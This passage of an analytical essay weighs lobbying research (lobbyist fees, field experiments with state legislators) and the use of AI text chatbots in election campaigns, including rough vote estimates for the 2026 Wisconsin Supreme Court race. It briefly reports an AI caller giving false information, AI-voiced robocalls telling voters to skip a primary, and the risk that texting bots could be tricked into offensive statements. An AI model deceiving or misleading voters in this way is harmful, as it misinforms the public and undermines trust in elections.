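The lost quarter may also include payment for knowledge. A former aide knows what her senator will accept and which arguments annoy him, but this stops being useful when he leaves office. An AI might learn some of it from his speeches and votes, but that wouldn't give it access to him.

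### Connections against expertise

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared connections and expertise more directly, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more when the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, but only 3 to 5 percent more when it included a relevant specialist. The researchers also estimated how much each lobbyist personally added to fees, and found that having many connections increased this amount but being a specialist did not.

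Lobbyists also followed politicians to new issues. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to them became more likely to start working on defence. We would not expect this if clients were paying for knowledge of health policy. When spending on an issue rose, most of the lobbyists who started working on it were not specialists, and the specialists' average revenue did not clearly rise.

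Expertise did seem to help lobbyists reach politicians from the other party. About 26 percent of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists. Persuasion theories can explain this, because a politician learns more when she hears from informed people on both sides.

The price of something depends on how scarce it is as well as how useful. If plenty of people can write a good memo on water heaters, clients won't pay much extra for one, even if no amendment could pass without it. Research may therefore be influential even though expertise earns only a small premium. But the small premium suggests that an AI with excellent research skills and no connections would be offering the part of the job that is already cheapest.

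Under the gatekeeper model, connected lobbyists may also charge higher fees because politicians trust them to be selective. Hirsch and colleagues tested this with reports from lobbyists for foreign governments. US law requires these lobbyists to list the individuals they contact, while domestic lobbyists have to name only the institution. They collected records of 13,146 contacts that 108 firms, representing 88 governments, made with members of Congress and their staff between 2007 and 2010.

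Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians whose politics were close to their own, and clients paid more for those contacts. But among lobbyists and politicians who were in contact, pairs with closer politics discussed fewer clients. The model predicts this pattern if lobbyists protect their best relationships by using them sparingly, and the pattern is harder to explain if they simply sell access to their friends.

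Foreign governments can't donate to US campaigns, so the clients' own donations don't explain the pattern. Another possible explanation is that a lobbyist with dozens of like-minded contacts spreads the same clients more thinly among them. The results also may not apply to a domestic client like the heater company, because congressional ethics rules restrict contact with embassy staff, and few foreign governments can do without a lobbyist.

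### Firms close to the Trump administration

The value of a connection rises and falls with elections. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones under President George W. Bush. In the first quarter of 2026, the ten highest-earning Democratic-leaning firms earned a combined $15.13 million, according to *K Street's partisan split persists in Q1* (Kunkel, 2026). Miller Strategies, a Republican-leaning firm, earned slightly more than that alone, and Ballard Partners earned $26.77 million.

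Brian Ballard, who runs the lobbying firm Ballard Partners, has long raised money for President Trump. Susie Wiles, who later became Trump's chief of staff, worked at the firm until 2019. Bloomberg Government reported that the firm's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to over $88 million. This was the most any firm had reported since the disclosure law took effect in 1996, even after adjusting for inflation, according to CBS News' *Susie Wiles' old lobbying firm, which has made $186 million under Trump* (2026). In the first three quarters of 2026, the firm earned over $98 million.

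Tariffs have probably helped. The Cato Institute's *Tariffs Don’t Drain the Swamp—They Fill It* (2026) estimates that the firm has earned $18.5 million from trade and tariff work since the start of 2025, and that its clients for such work rose from 10 to 44 in a year. The institute, which favours free trade, argues that connections are worth more when officials can grant exemptions product by product than when they follow published rules. If so, AI would be more useful to lobbyists where decisions follow published rules than where they depend on access to the White House.

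Ties to Trump don't explain all the growth, since established rivals also earned more in 2025. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* found record revenue at some firms and declines at others in the third quarter of 2026. Firms also know that a connection may not last. In Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Ballard Rises Fast as Trump Shakes Up DC Lobbying*, the Democratic lobbyist Steve Elmendorf said that firms take advantage of the moment but also build services and staff that can survive a change of power.

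Two Trump advisers told CBS News that the White House briefly banned Ballard from the West Wing in 2025 because his firm's approach on behalf of a cryptocurrency client had frustrated officials. He apologised and regained his standing, and the firm still had its record year. Nobody in that account accuses him of lying, but his recovery suggests that lobbyists can quickly regain lost trust, which would make the reputation bond smaller than the formula implies.

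### From fees to policy

Earnings records show what clients pay for, but not whether it changes policy. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients got a return. Clients presumably expect one, but they rarely know what would have happened without the lobbyist. If both sides hire well-connected people, each may be paying mainly to offset the other's influence.

A dispute over vaping shows how hard it is to tell what lobbyists are paid for. A subsidiary of the tobacco company Reynolds American has paid Ballard Partners millions of dollars since 2017. CBS News reports that the subsidiary gave $5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC on 30 April 2026. In May the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that could let large tobacco companies sell flavoured vapes. A week earlier, Ballard and tobacco executives had lunch with Trump, who rang health officials to complain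 about the agency.

The White House has suggested that the donation had nothing to do with the decision. Ballard says nobody at his firm lobbied the White House to authorise fruit-flavoured vapes. The dates and sums are public, but they can't show whether the money, the lunch, a good argument or Trump's existing opinion led to the decision.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed a random sample of 98 lobbying issues in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them. Each side's resources were only weakly related to whether it got what it wanted. One reason they give is that rich groups often did well in earlier contests and existing policy already reflects this, so they may need only to prevent change. Another is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side.

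These results make it less likely that an AI could win most disputes just by supplying more lobbying, but they don't show that lobbying is useless. If the heater company spends the most when it expects to lose, its spending could improve its chances even if it still often loses. The study also provides little evidence about an AI that lobbied on a far larger scale than anyone had before.

In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the research, Bombardini and Trebbi describe lobbying's effect on which policies governments adopt as one of the main unresolved problems. Random assignment would avoid many of the difficulties in measuring it, and a few researchers have managed to use it with real lawmakers.

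## Field experiments with real lobbyists and lawmakers

To run a field experiment on lobbying, a researcher needs a lobbyist who will let a computer choose which lawmakers to approach. The lobbyist then makes a real request about real legislation, and the researcher compares the lawmakers who received it with those who didn't. Nearly all of these experiments took place in US state legislatures, and all predate ChatGPT.

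### The same briefing from two people

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The first, in March 2016, is the most useful for judging how much the messenger matters, because two people gave legislators the same information. The legislators were in a southeastern state and had low pay, few staff and sessions of about four months. The information was about 16 bills to help veterans, each with some drawback. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans, at a cost to the state. Business groups opposed another, which would have encouraged employers to give veterans paid time off on Veterans Day.

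One messenger was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had been an intern at the legislature. He still went to meetings of its Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. The other messenger was a staffer for the caucus. Of 81 legislators, 24 were randomly assigned to the advocate and 29 to the staffer, with four of the 16 bills for each legislator. The messengers explained the bills in person at the legislators' offices. The advocate reported meeting 22 of his 24 legislators, and the staffer 25 of his 29.

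Legislators cosponsored a bill, meaning they added their names to it as supporters, 16.3 percent of the time without a briefing, 13.5 percent after the advocate's briefing and 26.7 percent after the staffer's.

The staffer was probably less effective than these raw figures suggest, because by chance he got more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose legislators cosponsor those two bills 60 percent of the time and the other fourteen 10 percent of the time. The average over all 16 bills is then about 16 percent. If the two popular bills make up a quarter of the staffer's briefings instead of an eighth, his average will be 22.5 percent even if he persuades nobody. More than half of his apparent lead would then come from the mix of bills he was given.

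Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing legislators' support for the same bill. The staffer's effect fell from about 10 percentage points to 4.0, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to +10. The advocate's effect was −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to +3. The researchers conclude that the same information worked when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. But both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect from either messenger, and chance could also explain the gap of about 5 points between them.

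An experiment a year earlier makes the staffer's effect more believable. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) tested similar briefings by the same staffer in the same legislature and found that they raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. That experiment had no advocate, so the comparison between the two messengers still depends on the 24 legislators the advocate was supposed to meet.

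The experiment also had only one person in each role, so the staffer may have been more persuasive because he worked for legislators or just because he was better at explaining bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer described working for a caucus in a Southern legislature and briefing about 75 legislators himself. If Zelizer was also the staffer in 2016, one of the two messengers was a researcher with a stake in the experiment.

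If the difference between the messengers is real, it limits what AI could do for a lobbyist. AI could improve the information in a memo, but both messengers here gave the same information, and a better memo doesn't change whom the legislator thinks the messenger works for. Legislators might respond to an AI assistant more as they did to the staffer if their own staff chose to use it.

The advocate's result also shows that a relationship with legislators is not always enough to win their support. He knew them well, which probably helped him get into 22 of 24 offices, but the meetings produced no detectable support. Perhaps legislators expected him to favour anything that helped veterans, and so learned little from his support about which of the 16 bills to back. The model of lobbyists as gatekeepers predicts that legislators will learn little from anyone who vouches for every request.

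### Research reports by e-mail

The other three experiments by Camp and colleagues involved professional lobbyists in a northeastern state, where legislators work all year and have high salaries. The lobbyists e-mailed research to a random selection of legislators and asked them to tweet their support for spending on colleges and students. The researchers counted tweets because many of these requests concerned state budget items, which legislators do not cosponsor or vote on separately.

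| Date | Lobbyist | How the information arrived | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate | In person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016 | A private college's own lobbyist | Two e-mails | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017 | The same college lobbyist | E-mail and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| March 2018 | President of a trade association of colleges | E-mail | Tweets | 0% | 0% |

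One of the college lobbyist's reports was a single page on a state programme that helped colleges pay for buildings and equipment. It explained when the programme began and how colleges could use the money, noted that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications, and claimed that the programme had helped create 10,000 jobs. A competent language model could write this page in seconds, so the experiments are a fair test of what a lobbyist might gain by sending out more reports like it.

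The percentages come from very few tweets. In May 2016, three legislators tweeted about the programme they had received research on, and six tweeted about the one they hadn't. The following year, the numbers were five and seven. These results rule out an increase of more than about 2.5 percentage points, but not a smaller one that would still be large in proportion, such as a rise from 3 percent to 4.5. In the last experiment nobody tweeted, so it provides little evidence about whether the e-mail was effective. The trade association's members were also lobbying hard at the time, with dozens of colleges meeting legislators on a single "Advocacy Day".

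Measuring support by tweets may miss the kind a lobbyist most wants. One legislator wrote back, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." A private conversation with the committee chair could do more for the budget than a tweet, but the researchers would have recorded nothing unless the legislator also tweeted. However, the college lobbyist thought tweets helped to build a coalition and told the researchers that getting them would be a big "win".

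Sending the research twice did not seem to help either. Most legislators took part in both the 2016 and 2017 experiments, and some received a report on the same programme in both years. Their rate of tweeting about it in the second year was 1.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent among those who had never received one. Each group had about 85 cases, so these rates represent one tweet and two tweets respectively.

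The professional lobbyists, like the advocate, were in frequent contact with legislators, but e-mailing a fact sheet with a college's logo makes little use of those relationships. A legislator can ignore it without embarrassment, and the office may reply with a form letter, as several did. These three experiments are therefore better evidence about mass e-mail than about what a trusted lobbyist can achieve in a conversation.

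### Restaurants and offices

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) varied where the lobbying took place. A lobbying firm in California randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group for meetings in their Capitol offices and another for meetings at a local restaurant, and it did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support the same state policy and say so on social media.

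Legislators in the restaurant group publicly supported the policy more often than those in the other two groups. The office meetings had no clear effect, as Camp and colleagues also found. In both studies, lobbyists with good access to legislators made an ordinary request in the usual way and gained little public support from them.

The size of the restaurant's effect is less certain. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' article for Good Authority, reports a difference of more than 25 percentage points between the restaurant group and either the office group or legislators whom nobody had contacted. Camp and colleagues cite the same study for a 12-point increase from lobbying legislators' staff.

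Both figures could be right if they describe different comparisons. If restaurant meetings raised support by 25 points and office meetings did nothing, the average effect of being lobbied would be 12.5 points. This explanation is a guess, but it fits better than the other possibility, that 25 points is the effect on those who went to the restaurant and 12 is the effect on everyone invited. In that case, only about half of those invited could have gone, and the researchers describe the acceptance rate as quite high. If the first explanation is right, the 12-point figure understates the effect of restaurant meetings.

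Even so, the estimate comes from a small sample. California has 120 state legislators, so each group had about 40, and 25 points is about ten people. The true effect could easily be half as large, or a good deal larger.

Grose and colleagues suggest several reasons why meeting in a restaurant might work. People constantly interrupt legislators in their offices, and a legislator who is relaxed and in a good mood may be more willing to agree. Leaving the office for an hour also suggests that both sides take the subject seriously. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for AI. If the restaurant works because it provides an hour of undivided attention, an AI might someday get that in another way. If it works because the legislator enjoys the company or finds it awkward to refuse someone across the table, that will be much harder for an AI to match,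 even one that writes excellent e-mails.

Lobbying at the restaurant worked best on legislators whose views were already close to the interest group's, and least well on those who were ideologically distant. This resembles the petition experiments, in which AI got signatures mainly from existing supporters, and fits the theory that lobbyists mostly help their allies act. The California lobbyist may have changed few minds and instead got people who already agreed with her to post.

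Meetings like this are common. The researchers also surveyed lobbyists in ten states, and 90 percent of those who replied said they had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting, such as a bar or a coffee shop. Only about 5 percent of the lobbyists they contacted replied, so the true figure could differ. Outsiders can rarely observe these conversations, and campaign finance reports don't record them.

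### Telling an office that its visitors are donors

In the experiments described so far, the lobbyists already had access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied how people get it. Records of donations and meetings can't show whether donations lead to meetings, because groups mostly give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway.

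The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO e-mailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. Each e-mail asked for a half-hour meeting, in person or by phone, with about a dozen of CREDO's local members.

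All of these people had given money to political campaigns, but the experiment randomly varied whether each office knew this. The e-mailed request to the scheduler described them as "active political donors" in 64 offices and as "concerned constituents" in the other 127. The rest of the e-mail was essentially the same. It didn't name the donors or suggest that they had given money to this particular politician.

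Labeling the visitors as donors led to meetings with more senior people, but not to more meetings. About 52 percent of the offices that were told about donors agreed to meet, compared with 57 percent of the others. The member of Congress or the chief of staff, who runs the office, took part in 12.5 percent of cases when the office knew the visitors were donors and 2.4 percent when it didn't. Including the next most senior staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent.

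These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from few meetings. Eight offices in the donor group made the member or chief of staff available, compared with three in the larger constituent group. So the evidence that donors get better access is stronger than the evidence that they get it three to five times as often.

The e-mail may also have understated the advantage that donors normally have. A large donor often hands the politician a cheque in person and gets to know her, whereas these offices learned only that some unnamed people had donated to somebody. The offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO Action cared a great deal about the bill, which would be a different reason to send someone senior.

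The difference in the experiment came from a few words describing the visitors, which better writing could not have replaced. An AI could search public contribution records to find which of an organisation's supporters have donated and mention this in the subject line, but that would help only organisations that have donors.

Access also isn't the same as influence. Only nine of the 191 politicians cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the bill never came to a vote. Kalla and Broockman say we can learn little from this, because so few cosponsored and some of those who did had never answered the e-mail. Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) note in *More than Mere Access* that researchers can't observe what happens between petitioners and legislators, so it remains unclear how privileged access turns into influence.

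### Calls from voters

The largest effects on actual votes come from experiments in which a legislator's own constituents made the request. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) randomly assigned Michigan state legislators to receive calls about an anti-bullying bill. A political consulting firm phoned people in each chosen district, briefly described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, then immediately connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. According to LSE's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), the calls made the chosen legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

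The effect didn't require many calls. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that compares such experiments, reports that the chosen legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls each, and that the effect was, if anything, slightly weaker in the group that received 65. The study was too small to measure differences between these groups reliably. The essay also lists an earlier experiment in New Hampshire in which an average of three messages raised support by 20 points.

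Yan (2020) compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, the staff calls made legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that the constituent calls persuaded them. This resembles the contrast between the advocate and the staffer, except that here the more persuasive callers could vote against the legislator at the next election.

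Legislators can also respond to the prospect of voters getting involved. In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener (2020) sent state legislators meeting requests from a women's group. When a request signalled that the group was mobilising constituents, male legislators were about twice as likely to respond.

Voters' opinions can influence legislators even if nobody calls. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed the public during a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008. They gave a random selection of legislators the results for their own districts, which affected how those legislators voted. But Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators had no interest in learning what the public thought. Perhaps polling helps most when it concerns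 a vote a few days away and someone brings the results to the legislator. A phone call is harder to ignore than a poll, and it shows that the voter cares enough to make it.

These results suggest that using AI to get constituents to act is more promising than using it to write to legislators directly. The petition experiments showed that an AI can get willing people to act after a few minutes' conversation, and the Michigan experiment showed that a few dozen people who act can change a legislator's vote. In the water-heater case, the consultant's AI would get about 118 extra signatures from four congressional districts, or about 30 in each, which is similar to the number of calls that worked in Michigan.

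The comparison favours the AI in several ways. Ringing a politician takes more nerve than signing a petition, so 30 signatures would probably mean far fewer than 30 calls, although connecting people on the spot, as the Michigan firm did, would raise the number. A member of Congress represents several times as many people as a Michigan legislator, so 30 calls may make less of an impression. An anti-bullying bill has few opponents, whereas the rival manufacturer could organise calls of its own. The Michigan legislators also had no reason to suspect that a machine had recruited the callers. If such campaigns became common, offices might start asking callers how they had heard about the bill.

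### The lawmakers whom lobbyists would not leave to chance

The college lobbyist in the northeastern state agreed to let a computer decide which legislators to contact, except for a few party leaders whom the lobbyist felt unable to leave out. Camp and colleagues also excluded some of the most important committee leaders from their 2018 experiment. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the legislators whose support matters most. For the heater company, one conversation with the committee chair could be worth more than forty with other members.

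Random assignment also leaves out a lobbyist's skill at choosing whom to ask. Suppose a request would win over 20 percent of one party's moderates and nobody else, and those moderates make up a tenth of the legislature. A lobbyist who approaches only them will succeed one time in five. An experiment that randomly assigns the same request across the whole legislature will find an average effect of 2 percentage points, which most of these studies would be too small to detect. An AI that was good at predicting who could be persuaded might therefore be more useful than the average effects suggest.

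Camp and colleagues also provided information late, after others had largely settled the content of the bills. They suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what to put in a bill or amending it in committee. The heater company's lobbyist, for example, wants to change "fifteen years" to "seven" before most of the House has heard of the clause. None of these experiments measured whether lobbyists succeed at changes like that, so a lobbyist could have a great deal of influence over wording even if an experiment finds no effect on tweets or cosponsors.

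Legislators also talk to one another, which makes any experiment harder to interpret. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, found that colleagues can follow when one legislator changes position. If a lobbyist persuades a legislator who then persuades a colleague in the comparison group, both groups become more supportive, the measured difference between them shrinks, and the experiment understates the lobbyist's effect.

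There is good reason to doubt that the missing effects are enormous, however. Lobbyists, party leaders, journalists, donors and constituents all make demands on the same legislator. Camp and colleagues point out that these influences can't all have large, consistent and independent effects, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. In *Lobbying and Democracy*, which does not use random assignment, Serlin and You (2025) estimate that lobbying has only a modest effect on votes in Congress. If AI multiplies the number of appeals, legislators will have to ignore a larger share of them.

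None of these experiments used an AI persuader, so they can show only which parts of lobbying seem to matter when people do it. A direct test could separately vary whether a person or an AI writes the briefing and whether a person or an AI delivers it. Varying who writes it would show whether better or faster research wins support when a trusted lobbyist presents it. Varying who delivers it would show whether legislators' offices are willing to deal with an AI and how they treat what it tells them.

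Such a test would need far more legislators than most of these studies had. If 10 percent of legislators normally cosponsor a bill, an experiment needs roughly 680 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point increase. Two groups of that size would include nearly a fifth of all state legislators in the United States. Researchers can reduce the number by using several bills at once, as Camp and colleagues did with the veterans' bills, but this helps less than it seems, because a legislator who likes one veterans' bill will probably like the others.

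## AI chatbots in real election campaigns

Election campaigns already use AI to talk to voters, mostly by text message, though some early attempts used phone calls. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, tried an AI caller named Ashley. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) reported that Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when a test conversation went off topic. The next month, robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to skip the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded by making most calls with AI-generated voices illegal, which may have encouraged campaigns to use text instead.

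### How AI texting works

A campaign first gives the vendor material for the AI to draw on. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Tom Carroll, co-founder of the texting company Convos, describes loading in a candidate's website, speeches and press releases, and says the AI will discuss only that information. The AI uses a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but keeping it off the open web makes it less likely to go astray as Ashley did.

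A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to a Republican strategist interviewed for *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Convos advises campaigns to introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. Its AI answers within 30 seconds, in any language. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, has a second AI check each answer before it goes out. The tool in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) replies in the candidate's voice and passes on the more sensitive messages.

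Convos then gives the campaign a score for each voter, from 0 for someone who despises the candidate to 100 for someone ready to work for the campaign. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, received every conversation with a summary and a score. He used the service although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block data centres that local people have not agreed to. He used the scores to find voters who strongly disagreed with him, and phoned them himself.

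Most campaigns would probably be more interested in the high scores. In the petition experiments, AI got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. A campaign could therefore gain more from a list of enthusiastic supporters for volunteers to ring on election day than from the few people whose minds its AI had changed.

The transcripts can also contain personal disclosures that have little to do with the election. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News about a woman who texted with the firm's AI for at least half an hour and then described coming to terms with her parents' racism. She wrote that she had never told anyone. The AI had introduced itself as a digital assistant, but she may not have realised that Santalucia was reading the conversation live.

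### From texts to votes in Wisconsin

The best-documented case so far is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of 7 April 2026. The ballot doesn't list the candidates' parties, but liberals backed Chris Taylor and conservatives backed Maria Lazar. Defend Our Courts, an outside group that supported Taylor, worked with Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message read, in part, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions".

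According to Defend Our Courts, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won the election by 905,490 votes to 600,256, a margin of about 20 percentage points.

Nobody has measured how many of those votes came from the AI, but a rough estimate needs only three numbers:

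extra votes = people who replied × share who switched to Taylor × share of switches that lasted until they voted.

The first number is about 10,000. The closest evidence for the second comes from election experiments by Lin and colleagues. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about 1 in 25 participants in the United States, and 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland, went from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them. For the third number, about one-third of the American effect remained after a month. Some of the Wisconsin conversations probably took place just before people voted, so the high case assumes that none of the effect faded.

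| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who switched to Taylor | 4% | 10% |
| Share of switches that lasted | One third | All |
| Extra votes for Taylor | 133 | 1,000 |
| Change in the margin | 133 | 2,000 |

The low case assumes that none of these voters would otherwise have voted in this race, so each adds one vote to Taylor's lead. The high case assumes that they would all have voted for Lazar, so each adds two.

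Both cases also assume that everyone who replied had a proper conversation and then voted, and that the AI affected them as much as it affected paid participants in an experiment. The first assumption is too generous, since some people reply to a campaign text only to swear. The second could overstate or understate the effect. People undecided about a little-known judge may have been easier to persuade than Trump supporters were in 2024, but they had not agreed to take part and could stop replying at any time.

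Even the high estimate is less than 1 percent of Taylor's margin. It would matter more in a closer race, but this court has had few of those recently. Pirlot (2026), in *Victory margins in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*, puts the liberal candidate's lead in 2025 at about 10 points. In 2019, a conservative won a seat by about 6,000 votes. A swing of 2,000 votes would have been a third of that margin, which is substantial for three weeks of texting but not enough to change the winner.

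### Why reach matters more than persuasiveness

If all 10,000 people who replied to the AI in Wisconsin had been Lazar supporters and it had converted every one of them, it would have changed the margin by 20,000 votes. Taylor would still have won by about 285,000 without the AI. If all 1.1 million people had replied and the AI had been only as persuasive as in the high case, it would have changed the margin by 220,000 votes.

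Doubling the number of replies has the same effect as doubling the AI's persuasiveness, because the formula multiplies the two. But replies could rise about a hundredfold, while persuasiveness in the high case could rise only tenfold before the AI was converting everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them.

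The low reply rate also limits how many extra votes AI can win by being more persuasive than humans. If human texters had been half as persuasive as the AI in the high case, they would have won 500 votes from the same replies, 500 fewer than the AI.

AI's ability to hold thousands of conversations at once is less valuable when few people reply. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in the contest between AI and humans, 10,000 conversations would take about 2,300 hours. Twenty people working full time could do that in three weeks. It would probably take fewer people, since someone texting can switch between conversations while waiting for replies. A well-funded campaign could manage this without AI. The labor saved would matter more to a small campaign, or to one that got many more replies.

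Texting may also remove much of the AI's advantage in persuasion. The AI's lead over skilled humans in the experiments depended on writing long replies quickly, and few people want to read 300 words in a text message. And an AI limited to the candidate's speeches and press releases may run out of facts sooner.

### How much human campaigning achieves

Campaigns run by people usually change few votes as well. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Some early contact changed people's minds, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow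 their party.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) also found that advertising had small effects, in 59 experiments that mostly used advertisements from the 2016 presidential election. Seeing an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their intended vote by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect varied little with the message, the sender or the audience.

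If AI texting resembles the methods Kalla and Broockman reviewed, its effect is probably close to zero, and even the low estimate for Wisconsin is too high. But a state court race without party labels is in some ways more like a primary than a presidential election, so zero may be too low. Conversations with a chatbot could also be more persuasive than leaflets, though few people have them.

Getting supporters to vote is often easier than changing people's minds. In the 2023 election for the same court, Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* tested letters from volunteers encouraging people to vote. One kind raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where only a third normally voted. Another kind, sent to a group with 69 percent turnout, had an effect too small to interpret. These are the organisation's own results, but it also published the disappointing one.

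If the letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points among 1.1 million people, they would produce 6,600 extra voters. That is more than six times the high estimate for the AI, even though the AI's effects in experiments were far larger than 0.6 points. The letters could have this effect because almost everyone who gets one at least sees it. An actual campaign would gain less, because writing 1.1 million letters would take a huge number of volunteers and some of the extra voters would choose another candidate.

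### Response rates and who reports them

Most of the other figures on AI texting come from companies that sell it or campaigns that paid for it.

| Who reported it | Interest | Texts sent | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, April 2026 | Client | 1.1 million | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, July 2026 | Vendor | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
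| Parsi's campaign, October 2026 | Client | 23,000 | 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, October 2026 | Vendor | 3 million | 35,000 | 1.2% |

These rates are similar, which makes them more believable. But Santalucia also told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people respond to Vector's texts. On 2.5 million texts, that would be at least 125,000 responses, several times the number of conversations he reported. Vector may not count one-word answers and requests to stop as conversations, or it may send several texts to each person.

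The difference affects whether AI texting could decide a close race. If 5 percent of the voters texted in Wisconsin had had a conversation, Taylor would have gained 5,500 votes in the high case, changing the margin by 11,000, more than enough to reverse the 2019 result. At the rate Defend Our Courts reported, the change would have been far too small to reverse it.

Santalucia adds that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That figure may overstate their interest, because it could include someone who answers only two texts an hour apart. He told Javaid that a similar share exchange ten or more texts, which is a better sign of interest.

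Human campaigners also get few replies. In the 2025 Wisconsin court race, volunteers and staff for the left-wing Working Families Party supported the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford. According to the party's *WFP Memo* (2025), they knocked on nearly 30,000 doors, made more than 190,000 calls, sent over 406,000 texts, and identified 15,408 voters for Crawford. That is about 2.5 percent of attempts, not counting people who answered but supported someone else. The party may have contacted friendlier voters than Defend Our Courts did, and it also knocked on doors and made calls, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better than AI at getting replies. It suggests that AI has not solved the problem of getting voters to answer.

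Companies that sell older texting services object to the new AI ones. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a platform through which people text voters, told Javaid that it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He thinks disclosing the use of AI would make it much better but would defeat the original purpose of this kind of texting. Nathan Rifkin, of the progressive firm Scale to Win, warned that an AI could give out false information, or that someone could trick it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both companies could lose business to AI, but Rifkin's warning is still plausible. One screenshot is enough to embarrass a candidate, and hostile voters have many chances to get one when a campaign is holding 10,000 conversations.

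Jessica Alter, co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, has less obvious reason to favour either side of the debate over chatbots. In July she said AI was a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate", meaning campaign texts. In October she told CBS News that chatbots might reach people who won't open the door to a canvasser. Both could be true, since chatbots may annoy most people but still suit a few.

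### What a proper test would need

There appear to be no published results yet on whether AI texting changed votes in the November 2026 midterms, and no randomised test of it in a real campaign. The vendors' figures don't measure this effect. A high score from Convos means that an AI rated a voter as sounding supportive, but she may have been supportive before the first text.

Texting a random half of the voters on a list and comparing the two halves would have almost no chance of measuring the AI's effect, because so few people reply. In the high case, the AI won 1,000 votes among 1.1 million people, an effect of 0.09 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need to ask almost 5 million people in each half how they voted, but only about 1.5 million people voted in the race.

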